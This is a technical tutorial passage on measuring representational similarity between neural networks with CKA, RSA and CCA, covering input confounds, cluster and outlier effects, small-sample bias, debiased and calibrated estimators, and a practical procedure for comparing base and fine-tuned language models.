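3. Repair the result. A table of inner products cannot have negative eigenvalues, but the subtraction can create some, so set these to zero and rescale what remains. (The rescaling has no effect on the final score.)
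4. Compute CKA from the two repaired tables.

On the 20 images, this correction lowers the scrambled pair's score from 0.99 to 0.43 and the pretrained and fine-tuned pair's score from 0.95 to 0.72, so the pretrained and fine-tuned pair now scores higher, as expected. RSA has an equivalent correction that uses Euclidean distances. It does not need the repair, because a rank correlation does not require valid inner products.

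A small example shows what the correction removes. Of four texts, A and B are in English, and C and D are in Spanish; A and C are long, and B and D are short; A and D are favourable, and B and C are not. If a centred similarity table for these texts depends on the three features separately, it is a weighted sum of three patterns, one each for language, length and sentiment. These patterns are uncorrelated, so we can do every step using only the weights.

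| Similarity table | Language | Length | Sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Base model | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Base model after subtracting 2 × inputs | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model after subtracting 1.6 × inputs | 0.8 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model after repair | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary CKA is 16 / (√21 × 4) = 0.87, because both models separate the languages strongly. Deconfounded CKA is 0, because only sentiment remains from the base model and only language from the fine-tuned model. Deconfounding also removes the −1.6, which showed that the fine-tuned model had stopped distinguishing long texts from short ones. Deconfounding can therefore discard evidence of what fine-tuning removed, as well as similarity that comes from the inputs.

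### How well the correction works

Cui and colleagues expected networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 to have similar early layers. They compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and counted how many pairs scored clearly above pairs of random networks. Averaged over the eight blocks, 24% of the pairs did so with CKA and 50% with deconfounded CKA. Deconfounding raised the share from none to all in blocks 3 and 4, but in blocks 5 to 8 the share was zero with both measures.

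The size of the gain also depends on how the random networks are made. In an earlier preprint, Cui and colleagues ran the same test with random networks made by shuffling the pretrained weights, and the average rose only from 41% to 51%.

The correction may fail in deep layers because it assumes that the input similarities enter each model's table linearly and additively. Adding higher powers of the input similarities to the regression barely improved the fit, though it helped slightly in the deeper layers. Cui and colleagues also tried subtracting the previous layer's table instead of the input table. This identified more pairs in some deep blocks and fewer in block 4, and they warn that it discards what all the earlier layers contributed. They also suggest that the deep layers may really differ, because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes. If so, finding no similarity there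 was the correct result. Under either explanation, there is little evidence that the correction works in the top layers, where fine-tuning usually changes a model most.

Their transfer-learning experiment is closer to a before-and-after comparison. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on 100 languages, to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning, with separate models for English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. They also fine-tuned an ImageNet network on four kinds of picture from DomainNet: photographs, clip art, sketches and quick drawings. They expected a model to change less when its fine-tuning domain was closer to its source domain, and they treated English as the language model's source domain. To measure closeness, they trained a classifier to tell two domains apart and used its test loss, which is higher when the domains are harder to distinguish.

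The table shows the rank correlation between domain similarity and the similarity of the pretrained and fine-tuned models, averaged over layers. The published version of the paper lowered the preprint's figures for deconfounded CKA, so the published figures are the ones to cite.

| Dataset | Version | CKA | Deconfounded CKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DomainNet | Preprint | 0.804 | 0.895 |
| DomainNet | Published | 0.675 | 0.751 |
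| Multilingual sentence pairs | Preprint | −0.358 | 0.924 |
| Multilingual sentence pairs | Published | −0.231 | 0.717 |

The negative correlations mean that models fine-tuned on languages further from English tended to look less changed when measured with ordinary CKA. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the inputs. They ran each model on its own domain's test set, scoring the Russian model on Russian sentences and the English model on English ones. The same design makes a comparison between film reviews and contracts unreliable, and the correction is meant to fix this problem.

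I would not put much weight on the size of the improvement. Each correlation ranks only four domains, and the small standard errors come from repeating the fine-tuning on those same domains. The expected order is also an assumption. Cui and colleagues report that the Russian model performed worst on its task, so it may have learned less and actually changed less. The four language versions are machine translations of the same benchmark, so they could have checked this directly by running all four models on all four test sets.

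Using the correction on text also requires choosing an input table, because sentences do not come as lists of numbers the way images come as pixel values. Cui and colleagues do not specify in the main text what they used. Word counts would remove similarity due to shared vocabulary, while averaged token embeddings would also remove some similarity of meaning. Both models need the same table. Embeddings from the fine-tuned model would be a poor source, since fine-tuning may have altered them.

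The correction matters less when every comparison uses the same inputs. Cui and colleagues tested how well differences in representation track differences in accuracy on corrupted images, using one fixed set of CIFAR-10 images. The correction raised the average rank correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145. They also checked whether CKA reliably rated a network with less added noise as closer to the original than one with more, across 19 corrupted versions of the dataset. Deconfounded CKA did so in 29% of cases and ordinary CKA in 18%, so most of the inconsistency between datasets remained after the correction.

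### Whether agreement about the inputs is real agreement

The opposing view is that similarity inherited from the inputs still counts, because a network does not have to preserve the arrangement of its inputs. Fine-tuning could have merged English with Russian. If it left them as far apart as before, the two models share structure that later layers can use. On this view even the 0.99 is correct, because both scrambled layers preserve the pixel similarities.

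*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) connects this disagreement to one in philosophy. Holists hold that a representation's content depends on its relations to other representations in the same system, so two systems with the same pattern of distances represent things alike by definition. Externalists hold that content depends on what in the world a representation responds to, so two systems with the same distances could represent different things. Dujmović and colleagues side with the externalists, and think most psychologists and neuroscientists implicitly do too.

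Cui and colleagues still regard ordinary CKA as meaningful within a single domain, and they say researchers should keep the input structure in some neuroscience applications. Ordinary CKA also does not always confuse trained networks with random ones. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compares eight measures on vision models and reports that linear CKA was among the best at telling trained models from untrained ones.

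Whether to subtract the input structure depends on the claim. If the claim is that fine-tuning preserved the arrangement of these texts, ordinary CKA measures this directly, and the subtraction would remove part of what CKA is meant to measure here. If the claim is that two models learned the same thing from their training, similarity that random networks would also show is not evidence for it. To compare models fine-tuned on different datasets, using a shared probe set is simpler than applying the correction.

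### Images of nothing but dogs

Restricting the inputs to one cluster also removes the structure between clusters. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a study built on winning entries to the ICLR 2026 Re-Align Challenge, argues that CKA does not separate agreement about categories from agreement about individual images. When the images span many categories, agreement about categories dominates the score, and CKA mostly measures whether both models are competent at the same task. The models with the highest CKA similarity were the lowest-capacity models in the pool. The study suggests that small models lack the capacity to develop idiosyncratic representations and rely on the category signal instead, though the scores alone do not establish that.

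One track of the challenge asked entrants to choose 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models would differ as much as possible. *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, the write-up of one entry, splits the activations into class means *M* and deviations from those means *W*. The centred similarity table then contains a term from *M* alone, a term from *W* alone and two mixed terms. The *M* term dominates when there are many well-separated classes. If all the images come from a single class, every row of *M* is the same, so centring removes *M* and leaves only the variation within the class.

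The entrants therefore used only dogs and their wild relatives, 125 ImageNet classes with 6,250 candidate images. Their final selection scored 0.554, which corresponds to a mean CKA of about 0.45. The restriction only partly explains that low figure. The entrants also searched the candidates for images that minimised CKA across 25 other models, and the runner-up scored 0.550. A random sample of dogs would show the effect of the restriction better.

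The restriction also leaves some of the categorical signal in place, contrary to the study's claim. The 118 dog breeds in the set are themselves ImageNet classes, which classifiers trained on ImageNet learn to separate. So *M* is not constant, and the breeds could still act as clusters. Similarly, a probe set of English film reviews has no clusters by language, but it may still have clusters by genre, length or star rating.

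### Different features with the same geometry

Clusters can also hide a change in which feature a model uses. Dujmović and colleagues call it a mimic effect when two systems respond to different features of the inputs but arrange the inputs in the same way. They call it a modulation effect when the similarity of two systems depends on which inputs the researcher picks.

Researchers trained an image network, VGG-16, to classify ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They trained other copies on images with one added pixel, whose position gave away the class. These copies relied on the pixel, classifying perfectly when it was present and near chance when it was absent. In one version, the researchers chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between classes in the ordinary network. The RSA score between this copy and the ordinary network was close to the highest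 possible when the test images contained the added pixels. The score was much lower when the positions did not match the class distances, and it was low when the test images lacked the added pixels.

The match was constructed deliberately, but another experiment by Dujmović and colleagues shows that such mimicry could plausibly arise by accident. They placed the pixels according to a simple hierarchy of categories, with animate things near one another, inanimate things elsewhere, and faces apart from bodies. Networks trained on those pixels matched activity in the human visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. Many features follow such a hierarchy, since cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship. As Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment does not establish how often accidental mimicry happens in existing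 datasets. Some of their other choices also favour cluster structure, such as computing RSA on the five most typical images from each class in the CIFAR-10 comparison.

Fine-tuning could change the feature a model relies on without changing the geometry of its representations. Suppose the base model separates film reviews by their emotional words, and fine-tuning teaches it to use their length, because the complaints in the training data are mostly long. On a probe set with the same association, both models separate complaints from praise, so the similarity score stays high. Adding short complaints and long praise would break the association and lower the score. Dujmović and colleagues recommend controlled tests of this kind, along with a wider range of datasets. They doubt that regression can solve the problem, since it can only remove confounds that the researcher has identified. *Decoding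 Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience, similarly argues that many internal organisations can produce the same distances between representations.

### Moving part of the probe set

Cluster structure can also push a score down. Davari and colleagues proved what happens to linear CKA when some inputs move together and the rest stay still. Leave a fraction ρ of the inputs, the set *S*, in place, and move all the others a distance *c* in one direction. As *c* grows, CKA between the original and altered representations approaches

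$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar x_S\rVert^2}{\mathrm{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},\qquad D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $\bar x_S$ is the mean of the unmoved inputs after centring the whole set, $\mathrm{E}\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the average squared length of an input's activations, and the λs are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. *D* estimates how many directions the representation effectively uses. The limit depends on how far apart the moved and unmoved inputs were before the move, not on the direction of the move. It is close to 1 if they were already the two dominant clusters and close to 0 if they had nearly the same mean.

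Davari and colleagues tested this on 20,000 artificial points, half from each of two 1,000-dimensional cubes whose centres were 1.1 apart. Moving one cube away from the other brought CKA below 0.2, although the points within each cube kept their relative positions. The limit given by the formula is about 0.11. They then took a network's activations on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and moved one class in a direction that kept it on the right side of every classification boundary. CKA fell to nearly 0, but the same linear classifier classified more than 90% of the images correctly before and after the move.

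The same effect explains why the shift confined to task text lowers CKA only on a blend. Fine-tuning a classifier could plausibly produce such shifts between classes, since it tends to push examples with different labels further apart. Davari and colleagues also saw a shift that they had not explicitly trained for. They trained a network to produce high CKA between all its layers while keeping its outputs, and accuracy barely moved, from 85.9% to 85.5%. In the last hidden layer, training had displaced a group of images from one class. They add that these shifts may not occur in many applications.

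The theorem also covers moving a single input. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 100 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the mean, the score approaches about 0.001 as the outlier moves further away. In the CIFAR-10 test, moving one image also lowered the score, but the image had to move much further than a whole class did.

An input that produces unusually large activations in both models can make them look alike even if they are unrelated. Two unrelated models, each with 100 units of equal variance, have a CKA of about 0.09 on a probe set of 1,000 texts because of chance overlap in the finite sample. If one text has an activation vector 20 times the typical length in both models, CKA rises to about 0.90. Language models often have very large activations at the first token of a text, so token-level probe sets can contain many such outliers.

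### Scoring within clusters and without the most influential inputs

These results suggest two checks, which need no further runs of either model.

To score within clusters, researchers can label each text by whatever is likely to group the inputs, such as language, source, class or length band. They then subtract each cluster's mean from its rows, separately in each model, and compute CKA on what remains. In the example of English and Russian texts, this lowers the score from 0.97 to 0. A separate score for each cluster is also useful, because a pooled score can hide a large change in one cluster. Debiased CKA is safer for these separate scores because each uses fewer inputs.

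| Overall CKA | CKA within clusters | Likely reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Fine-tuning largely preserved the arrangement of these texts |
| High | Low | The models share the clusters but arrange the texts inside them differently |
| Low | High | Fine-tuning moved the clusters relative to one another |
| Low | Low | The arrangement changed inside the clusters, and perhaps between them |

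Subtracting cluster means removes any movement of the clusters relative to one another, which may be the main effect of fine-tuning, so the within-cluster score should accompany the overall score rather than replace it. Cluster labels should come from the texts or the base model, because clusters found in the fine-tuned model would depend on the change being studied.

Embedding research offers a more thorough version of the subtraction. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that a text's source or language biases similarity scores between documents, and that removing linear information about those attributes from the embeddings substantially reduces the bias. Another option is CKA with a narrow radial kernel, which compares only close neighbours and whose score did not change when Davari and colleagues moved one of their cubes. But they found it generally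 less informative, and *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that it is more sensitive than linear CKA to which inputs are used.

The check for influential inputs uses the centred similarity tables *K* and *L* of the two models. Since the numerator of CKA is the sum of $K_{ij}L_{ij}$ over all pairs, the share that involves input *i* is

$$s_i=\frac{\sum_j K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sum_{k,j}K_{kj}L_{kj}}.$$

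The shares add up to 1, so in a set of 1,000 texts the average is 0.001, and a text with a share of 0.3 is worth checking. An outlier in only one model may not show up in these shares, because it mainly inflates the denominator. Computing the shares again with *K* in both places, and then with *L* in both places, can catch it. The next step is to remove the top 1% of inputs by any of the three shares, centre the remaining activations again and recompute the score. If the score drops from 0.90 to 0.10, the original value was due to a few texts. Those texts may still matter, for instance if they contain a phrase that fine-tuning taught the model to react to, so it is better to read them before leaving them out.

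## How many inputs are needed for a given model width

Splitting a probe set into clusters leaves fewer inputs for each score, and ordinary CKA goes up when inputs are few relative to the layer's width. The effect is large at the widths of current language models. With 4,096 units and 500 texts, two unrelated representations can score 0.89.

### Why few inputs raise the score

CKA's numerator is a sum over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself, and Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, trace the bias to these self-pairs. With *K* and *L* for the two models' similarity tables, the sum splits into

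$$\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}=\sum_{i\neq j}K_{ij}L_{ij}+\sum_i K_{ii}L_{ii}.$$

The terms in the second sum are never negative, because $K_{ii}$ is the squared length of an activation vector. The second sum has *n* terms and the first has about *n*², but each term in the second can be very large. If the *d* units are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1 (isotropic data), a text's inner product with itself is about *d*, while its inner product with another text is typically about ±√*d*.

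If the two models are unrelated, the products for different texts cancel out and the self-pairs leave a numerator of about *nd*². The denominator is about *n*²*d* + *nd*², so CKA comes to *d*/(*n* + *d*) instead of 0. Murphy and colleagues quote a slightly more exact approximation by Smilde and colleagues, which allows for different widths $d_1$ and $d_2$:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{d_1d_2}{\sqrt{\big(d_1^2+(n+1)d_1\big)\big(d_2^2+(n+1)d_2\big)}}.$$

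A fine-tuned model has the same width as its base, which reduces this to *d*/(*d* + *n* + 1).

| Inputs (*n*) | Chance level, *d* = 768 | Chance level, *d* = 4,096 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 5,000 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives the chance level as *d*/*n* to leading order, where *d* is the number of units and *n* is the number of inputs. This approximation is good only when *n* is much larger than *d*. With 4,096 units and 500 texts, it gives 8.2, which is not a possible score.

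### Why real activations score lower by chance

In real activations, a few directions usually carry much of the variance, so the effective dimension *D* from the previous section is smaller than the width. For Gaussian data with the same *D* in both models, the chance level is *D*/(*D* + *n* + 1), which does not depend on the width itself.

| Effective dimension of a 4,096-unit layer | *n* = 500 | *n* = 5,000 | *n* = 50,000 |
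| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.008 |
| 40 | 0.07 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |

The analyst doesn't need to know the true *D* to find the chance level. If we shuffle the rows of one representation matrix, so that each text in the base model meets a random text in the fine-tuned one, the average CKA over all possible shuffles is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\hat D_X\hat D_Y}}{n-1},$$

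where $\hat D_X$ and $\hat D_Y$ are the effective dimensions computed from the probe set after centring. In the four-text example at the start of the report, they are 1.47 and 1.74, which gives 0.53. The CKA of 0.62 in that example was therefore only a little above what the same numbers would give in random order.

### What this does to a fine-tuning comparison

A fine-tuned model is related to its base, so the chance level alone doesn't give the size of the error. Let ρ be the CKA that an unlimited supply of texts would give. For isotropic data the different-text pairs now contribute ρ*n*²*d* to the numerator and the self-pairs still contribute *nd*², so

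$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{ordinary}}\approx\frac{\rho+d/n}{1+d/n}.$$

The general bias formula in Chun and colleagues' appendix reduces to this when the data are isotropic and the analyst records every unit. Subtracting both sides from 1 makes the damage easier to see:

$$1-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{ordinary}}\approx\frac{1-\rho}{1+d/n}.$$

Using too few inputs makes the change look smaller than it is by a factor of 1 + *d*/*n*, where *d* is the model's width and *n* is the number of inputs. Gröger and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where the number of inputs is fixed and the width grows without limit, the similarity score of two partly similar representations tends to 1 whatever its true value.

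Suppose a layer has 768 units, as in the 12-layer BERT, and its true CKA is 0.71 on task text and 0.93 on generic text.

| Inputs (*n*) | Task text (true 0.71) | Generic text (true 0.93) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 277 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 5,000 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

Labelled task examples are often scarce while generic text is plentiful, so an analyst might well use 277 task examples and 5,000 generic texts. The scores would then be 0.92 for the task examples and 0.94 for the generic texts, and a large difference would almost disappear. With only 150 task examples, the task score would be 0.95, and fine-tuning would appear to have affected the task text less than the generic text.

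Using the same *n* for both corpora restores the order here, but only because both have the same effective dimension. Task text often has a lower effective dimension than generic text. Suppose the true CKA is 0.80 on both corpora, *n* is 1,000, and the effective dimension is 20 for task text and 300 for generic text. Ordinary CKA is then 0.80 on task text and 0.85 on generic text, a gap that comes entirely from the estimator.

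Collecting more text reduces the error. Keeping the error below 0.01 when the true value is 0.7 takes about 29 inputs per effective dimension. That is roughly 1,200 inputs if the effective dimension *D* is 40, but 119,000 for an isotropic layer of 4,096 units.

### CCA with fewer inputs than units

CCA fails more completely. Each centred column of a representation matrix is a list of *n* numbers that sum to zero, so it lies in a space of *n* − 1 dimensions. If a layer has at least *n* − 1 units, and *n* − 1 of its centred columns are linearly independent on the probe set, weighted combinations of its units can produce any list in that space. When this is true of both models, every combination in one has an exact match in the other, and every correlation is 1. This is the simplest case of Kornblith and colleagues' theorem about measures that are unaffected by invertible linear maps.

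Software can hide this failure. Only *n* − 1 correlations are non-zero, so code that divides their sum by *d* returns (*n* − 1)/*d* instead of 1, and neither value depends on what the models learned. Dividing by *d* probably explains why Gröger and colleagues saw mean CCA peak where *d* is about equal to *n* and then decline as the width grew.

CCA can find high correlations between unrelated data even when there are somewhat more inputs than units. With *n* inputs and *d* units, where *n* is above *d*, the average squared correlation for unrelated data is *d*/(*n* − 1), or 0.77 for 1,000 texts and 768 units. A low effective dimension doesn't reduce this average, because CCA gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as the direction with the most.

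SVCCA's filter lowers this chance level. If it keeps *m* directions in each model, the chance level for the squared correlation falls to about *m*/(*n* − 1). With 500 texts, a layer in which 50 directions hold 99% of the variance would have a chance level of 0.10. But when the variance is spread evenly, the filter must keep nearly all the directions that 500 texts can span to retain 99% of it, so it barely lowers the chance level. SVCCA scores should therefore be reported with both *m* and *n*.

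Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, proposed projection-weighted CCA, which averages the canonical correlations and gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original activations. This reduces the influence of noise when there are many inputs. But if every correlation is 1, the weighted average is also 1, and in Gröger and colleagues' simulations the measure rose towards its maximum once the width *d* reached about the number of inputs *n*.

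Kornblith and colleagues tested these measures on ten image networks that differed only in their random initialization. Each layer's closest match in another network should be the layer in the same position.

| Measure | Correct layer found |
| --- | --- |
| CCA (mean correlation) | 1.4% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| SVCCA (mean squared correlation, 99% threshold) | 15.1% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

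SVCCA also failed at every other truncation threshold tested. A shortage of inputs may partly explain this failure, since convolutional layers can have more units than there are images. All the measures did better than chance on Transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

### Random matrices and shuffled brain recordings

To show the bias in CKA, Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had the same number of rows but between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose as the second matrix widened, while the debiased version stayed at zero. The chance formula predicts about 0.07 at 10 columns, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000. The chance level can't go higher here because the first matrix's width is fixed. It approaches 1 only when both representations are wide.

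They then compared two image networks with recordings of brain activity in people looking at the same pictures. They used 720 images for functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, and 1,854 for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. As controls, they replaced the recordings with random numbers or shuffled them so that each picture was paired with the response to another. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher in the true order than in the shuffled order for fMRI, and equal in both orders for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for both controls. In the true order, it was slightly positive for fMRI and zero for MEG. It also showed the known match between early visual areas and early network layers, which ordinary CKA had obscured.

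Ordinary CKA gave shuffled recordings a lower score than random numbers. Murphy and colleagues suggest that CKA responds to a general structure in brain data as well as to the pictures. The shuffle formula gives a simpler explanation. Neighbouring measurements in a recording rise and fall together, so the recording has a low effective dimension, which shuffling does not change. Independent random numbers have a high effective dimension and therefore a higher chance level. As this explanation predicts, giving the random numbers the same mean and spread as each measurement did not change their score, because they were still independent of one another.

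### The debiased estimator

Debiased CKA leaves the self-pairs out. Take the tables $K=XX^{\top}$ and $L=YY^{\top}$ from the uncentred activations, and set their diagonals to zero to get $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$. Then compute

$$h(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}\mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}\mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1}{n-2}\right]$$

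and

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{h(K,L)}{\sqrt{h(K,K)\,h(L,L)}}.$$

The first term in the brackets compares the tables over pairs of different inputs. The other two terms centre the tables, again without pairing an input with itself. Song and colleagues derived *h*, and Kornblith and colleagues used it in CKA in a later version of their paper.

For the four texts at the start of the report, the ordinary CKA score is 0.62 and the debiased score is 0.18. The ordinary score is the exact CKA for those four texts, so it needs no correction if the claim is only about them. But claims about task text or generic text are almost always about a larger population from which the inputs are a sample. For those claims, the debiased score is the less biased estimate, though four texts are far too few to trust it.

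Although *h* is an unbiased estimate, a ratio of unbiased estimates is still slightly biased. Chun and colleagues show that averaging each of the three *h* values over several probe sets before dividing reduces the remaining error.

### When the units are a sample too

Debiased CKA returns zero on random matrices, which Murphy and colleagues took to mean that it no longer depends on the number of units. Chun and colleagues reply that it returns zero because it corrects for the number of inputs, and that it still depends on how many units the researcher recorded when the true similarity isn't zero.

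A brain recording covers a small sample of a region's neurons. The denominator of CKA compares each representation with itself, so it includes terms that pair each recorded neuron with itself. These terms make the denominator too large and the score too small. If *Q* neurons come from each of two populations with effective dimension *D*, and all neurons have equal variance, debiased CKA shrinks by a factor of about 1/(1 + (*D* − 1)/*Q*). In one of Chun and colleagues' simulations, *D* is 300, so two perfectly matching populations would score about 0.40 with 200 neurons from each. Their estimator also removes the terms that pair a neuron with itself. When they compared two separate groups of electrodes in the same brain region of one monkey, where the score should be 1, their estimator came close to 1 with few electrodes, while the other estimators scored well below 1.

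A before-and-after comparison rarely needs this second correction, because the analyst can record all 4,096 units of a layer. Applying it anyway would estimate the similarity of two larger layers that don't exist. In simulations with every unit recorded and a real shared signal, Gröger and colleagues found that a version of Chun and colleagues' estimator stayed near its maximum, far above debiased CKA. The correction is appropriate if the analyst keeps only a random subset of units to reduce storage. Both models would then supply the same units, so the numerator would need correcting too, as in Chun and colleagues' comparisons of one set of neurons across repeated trials.

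### Calibration by shuffling

Debiased CKA fixes one measure. Gröger and colleagues offer a procedure for any similarity measure with a known maximum:

1. Compute the score *s* on the correctly matched rows.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Put *s* and the shuffled scores in one sorted list and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ.
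4. Report (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ.

For linear CKA on isotropic data, the rescaling returns ρ almost exactly if τ is close to the chance level *d*/(*n* + *d*). In the case with 277 task examples, *s* is 0.92 and τ is about 0.73, which gives back 0.71. Gröger and colleagues also found close agreement between calibrated and debiased CKA in simulations. The shuffling takes little computation, because the similarity tables need computing only once and each shuffle just relabels them. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles added 20 milliseconds per pair of layers.

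They applied the method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that as models grow, their representations become more alike, even between image and language models. They compared 204 image-language model pairs on 1,024 captioned images, using the best-matching layers in each pair. Linear CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. All 204 pairs still scored above chance, but much of the apparent growth in similarity had come from the models' greater width and depth.

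Depth matters in that study because it takes the highest score across layers, and the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Debiased CKA doesn't correct for this search over layers. The remedy is to apply each shuffle to all layers at once, record the maximum score, and calibrate the observed maximum against these shuffled maxima. Debiased CKA's correlation with capability was 0.65 before this calibration and −0.01 afterwards. Comparing layer 10 of the base model with layer 10 of the fine-tuned model doesn't require this correction, because it involves no search over layers.

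Nearest-neighbour measures are much less affected by width. Mutual *k*-nearest neighbours finds each input's *k* closest inputs in both models and reports the average fraction that the two lists share. For two unrelated models and *n* inputs, this fraction is *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, whatever the models' width. With *k* = 10, that is 0.04 for 277 texts and 0.002 for 5,000, so comparing scores across corpora of different sizes is still unsafe. Calibrating the scores against this chance level doesn't fully solve the problem, because the ten nearest of 5,000 texts lie closer together than the ten nearest of 277, and a smaller change can reorder them.

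The shuffled baseline represents the case where the two models' representations are unrelated. This is almost never true of a fine-tuned model and its base, so a small p-value is of little interest here.

### RSA does not share the bias

RSA correlates only distances between different inputs, so it has no self-pairs to leave out. The correlation also subtracts the average distance, so unrelated models score about zero on average. Gröger and colleagues argue that measures built from all pairwise distances generally depend on width as CKA does, but in their simulations RSA was the exception, and its score stayed near zero as *d*/*n* grew.

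The one danger is correlating the full distance tables, including the diagonal. Every input is at distance zero from itself in both models, and in a wide layer all the other distances are large and similar, so the shared zeros largely determine the correlation. With squared Euclidean distances, Pearson correlation and isotropic data, the chance level becomes *d*/(*d* + 2*n*), where *d* is the number of units and *n* is the number of texts. For 4,096 units and 500 texts, this is 0.80.

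RSA scores can still be noisy when *n* is small, even though there are many pairs. For 277 texts there are 38,226 distances, but one unusual text affects 276 of them. A standard error that treats the distances as independent will be much too small.

### Tokens from the same document

If each token gets its own row, 200 documents easily yield 5,000 rows, but these are not 5,000 independent inputs. Tokens from the same document share its subject, its style and often much of their context, so their activations are similar.

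This undermines the debiased estimator as well as the error bars. Debiasing removes the pairs in which a token meets itself, but keeps those in which it meets its neighbours, and these behave like weaker self-pairs. Suppose each document supplies 25 tokens, and a share *s* of the activation variance comes from a part that all tokens in a document have in common. A token then shares its document with a fraction *q* = 24/4,999 of the other tokens. For two unrelated models with isotropic data, debiased CKA comes to about

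$$\frac{q s^2 d}{1+q s^2 d}.$$

| Share of variance common to the document | Debiased CKA of unrelated models, *d* = 768 |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.48 |
| 75% | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0.79 |

The last value is what ordinary CKA would give on 200 independent inputs. A lower effective dimension would reduce all of these figures, but the standard formula does not remove the problem. The same problem arises with several solutions to one maths problem or many prompts from one template. Chan and colleagues' 32 maths solutions are at most 32 independent texts, however many tokens they contain.

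The simplest fix is to draw one random token per document, compute the three *h* values on those 200 rows, repeat with new draws, and average each value across draws before dividing. Any token can be drawn, but no draw contains two tokens from the same document. However, the score then no longer covers how a model arranges the tokens within a document.

Shuffled baselines need a similar adjustment. Gröger and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the rows are interchangeable, and for grouped data they recommend shuffles that preserve the groups. Here, such a shuffle matches all 25 tokens of one document with the 25 tokens of another. Shuffling individual tokens would break up the documents and give a threshold close to zero for the debiased score, even where unrelated models would score 0.48.

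Error bars should also come from resampling whole documents. The usual bootstrap, which draws documents with replacement, has a flaw in this setting. When it picks a document twice, the two copies form identical pairs that debiasing doesn't remove, and the score rises. Leaving documents out avoids this. Divide the 200 documents at random into *g* = 20 groups of ten, recompute the score 20 times with a different group missing each time, and combine the results:

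$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{g-1}{g}\sum_{k=1}^{g}\big(s_{(k)}-\bar s\big)^2},$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the score without group *k* and $\bar s$ is the average of the 20 scores. For the gap between two separate corpora, the standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

### A procedure

1. Count the independent documents in each corpus and use the same number from each, with the same number of tokens per document. The smaller corpus sets the limit. Equal numbers matter even with debiased CKA, since its remaining error and its noise both depend on *n*.
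2. Compute debiased CKA on one token per document, averaged over repeated draws. Report ordinary CKA as well if the result has to be comparable with older papers.
3. Repeat the calculation on random subsets of 50, 100, 200, 400 documents and so on, with several subsets of each size, and plot the average score against *n*. Ordinary CKA should fall along the curve in the table for 768 units. Debiased CKA should be roughly level from the start, with less scatter as *n* grows. If it keeps drifting downward, look for near-duplicate texts or hidden groups.
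4. Stop when doubling *n* moves the score by less than its standard error and that error is small compared with the difference of interest. If the smaller corpus runs out first, give the score with its interval and make no claim about a gap that the interval could account for.
5. Run the whole calculation once more with the documents shuffled in one model. The debiased score should be close to zero, and anything clearly above that points to a fault in the sampling or the code.
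6. State the width, the number of documents, the number of tokens and the estimator next to every score.

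## Which tokens to read: positions, pooling and prompt format

Drawing one random token per document keeps the rows independent, but it samples all positions equally, and fine-tuning rarely changes them equally. A classifier usually uses the representation of one particular token, and chat training often computes the loss only on the answer tokens. A similarity score therefore depends on which tokens the analyst reads and how the analyst combines them.

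| Tokens read | What this can hide or distort |
| --- | --- |
| Every token | Changes at rare positions get lost among the rest, long texts count for more than short ones, and a few tokens with huge activations can determine the score |
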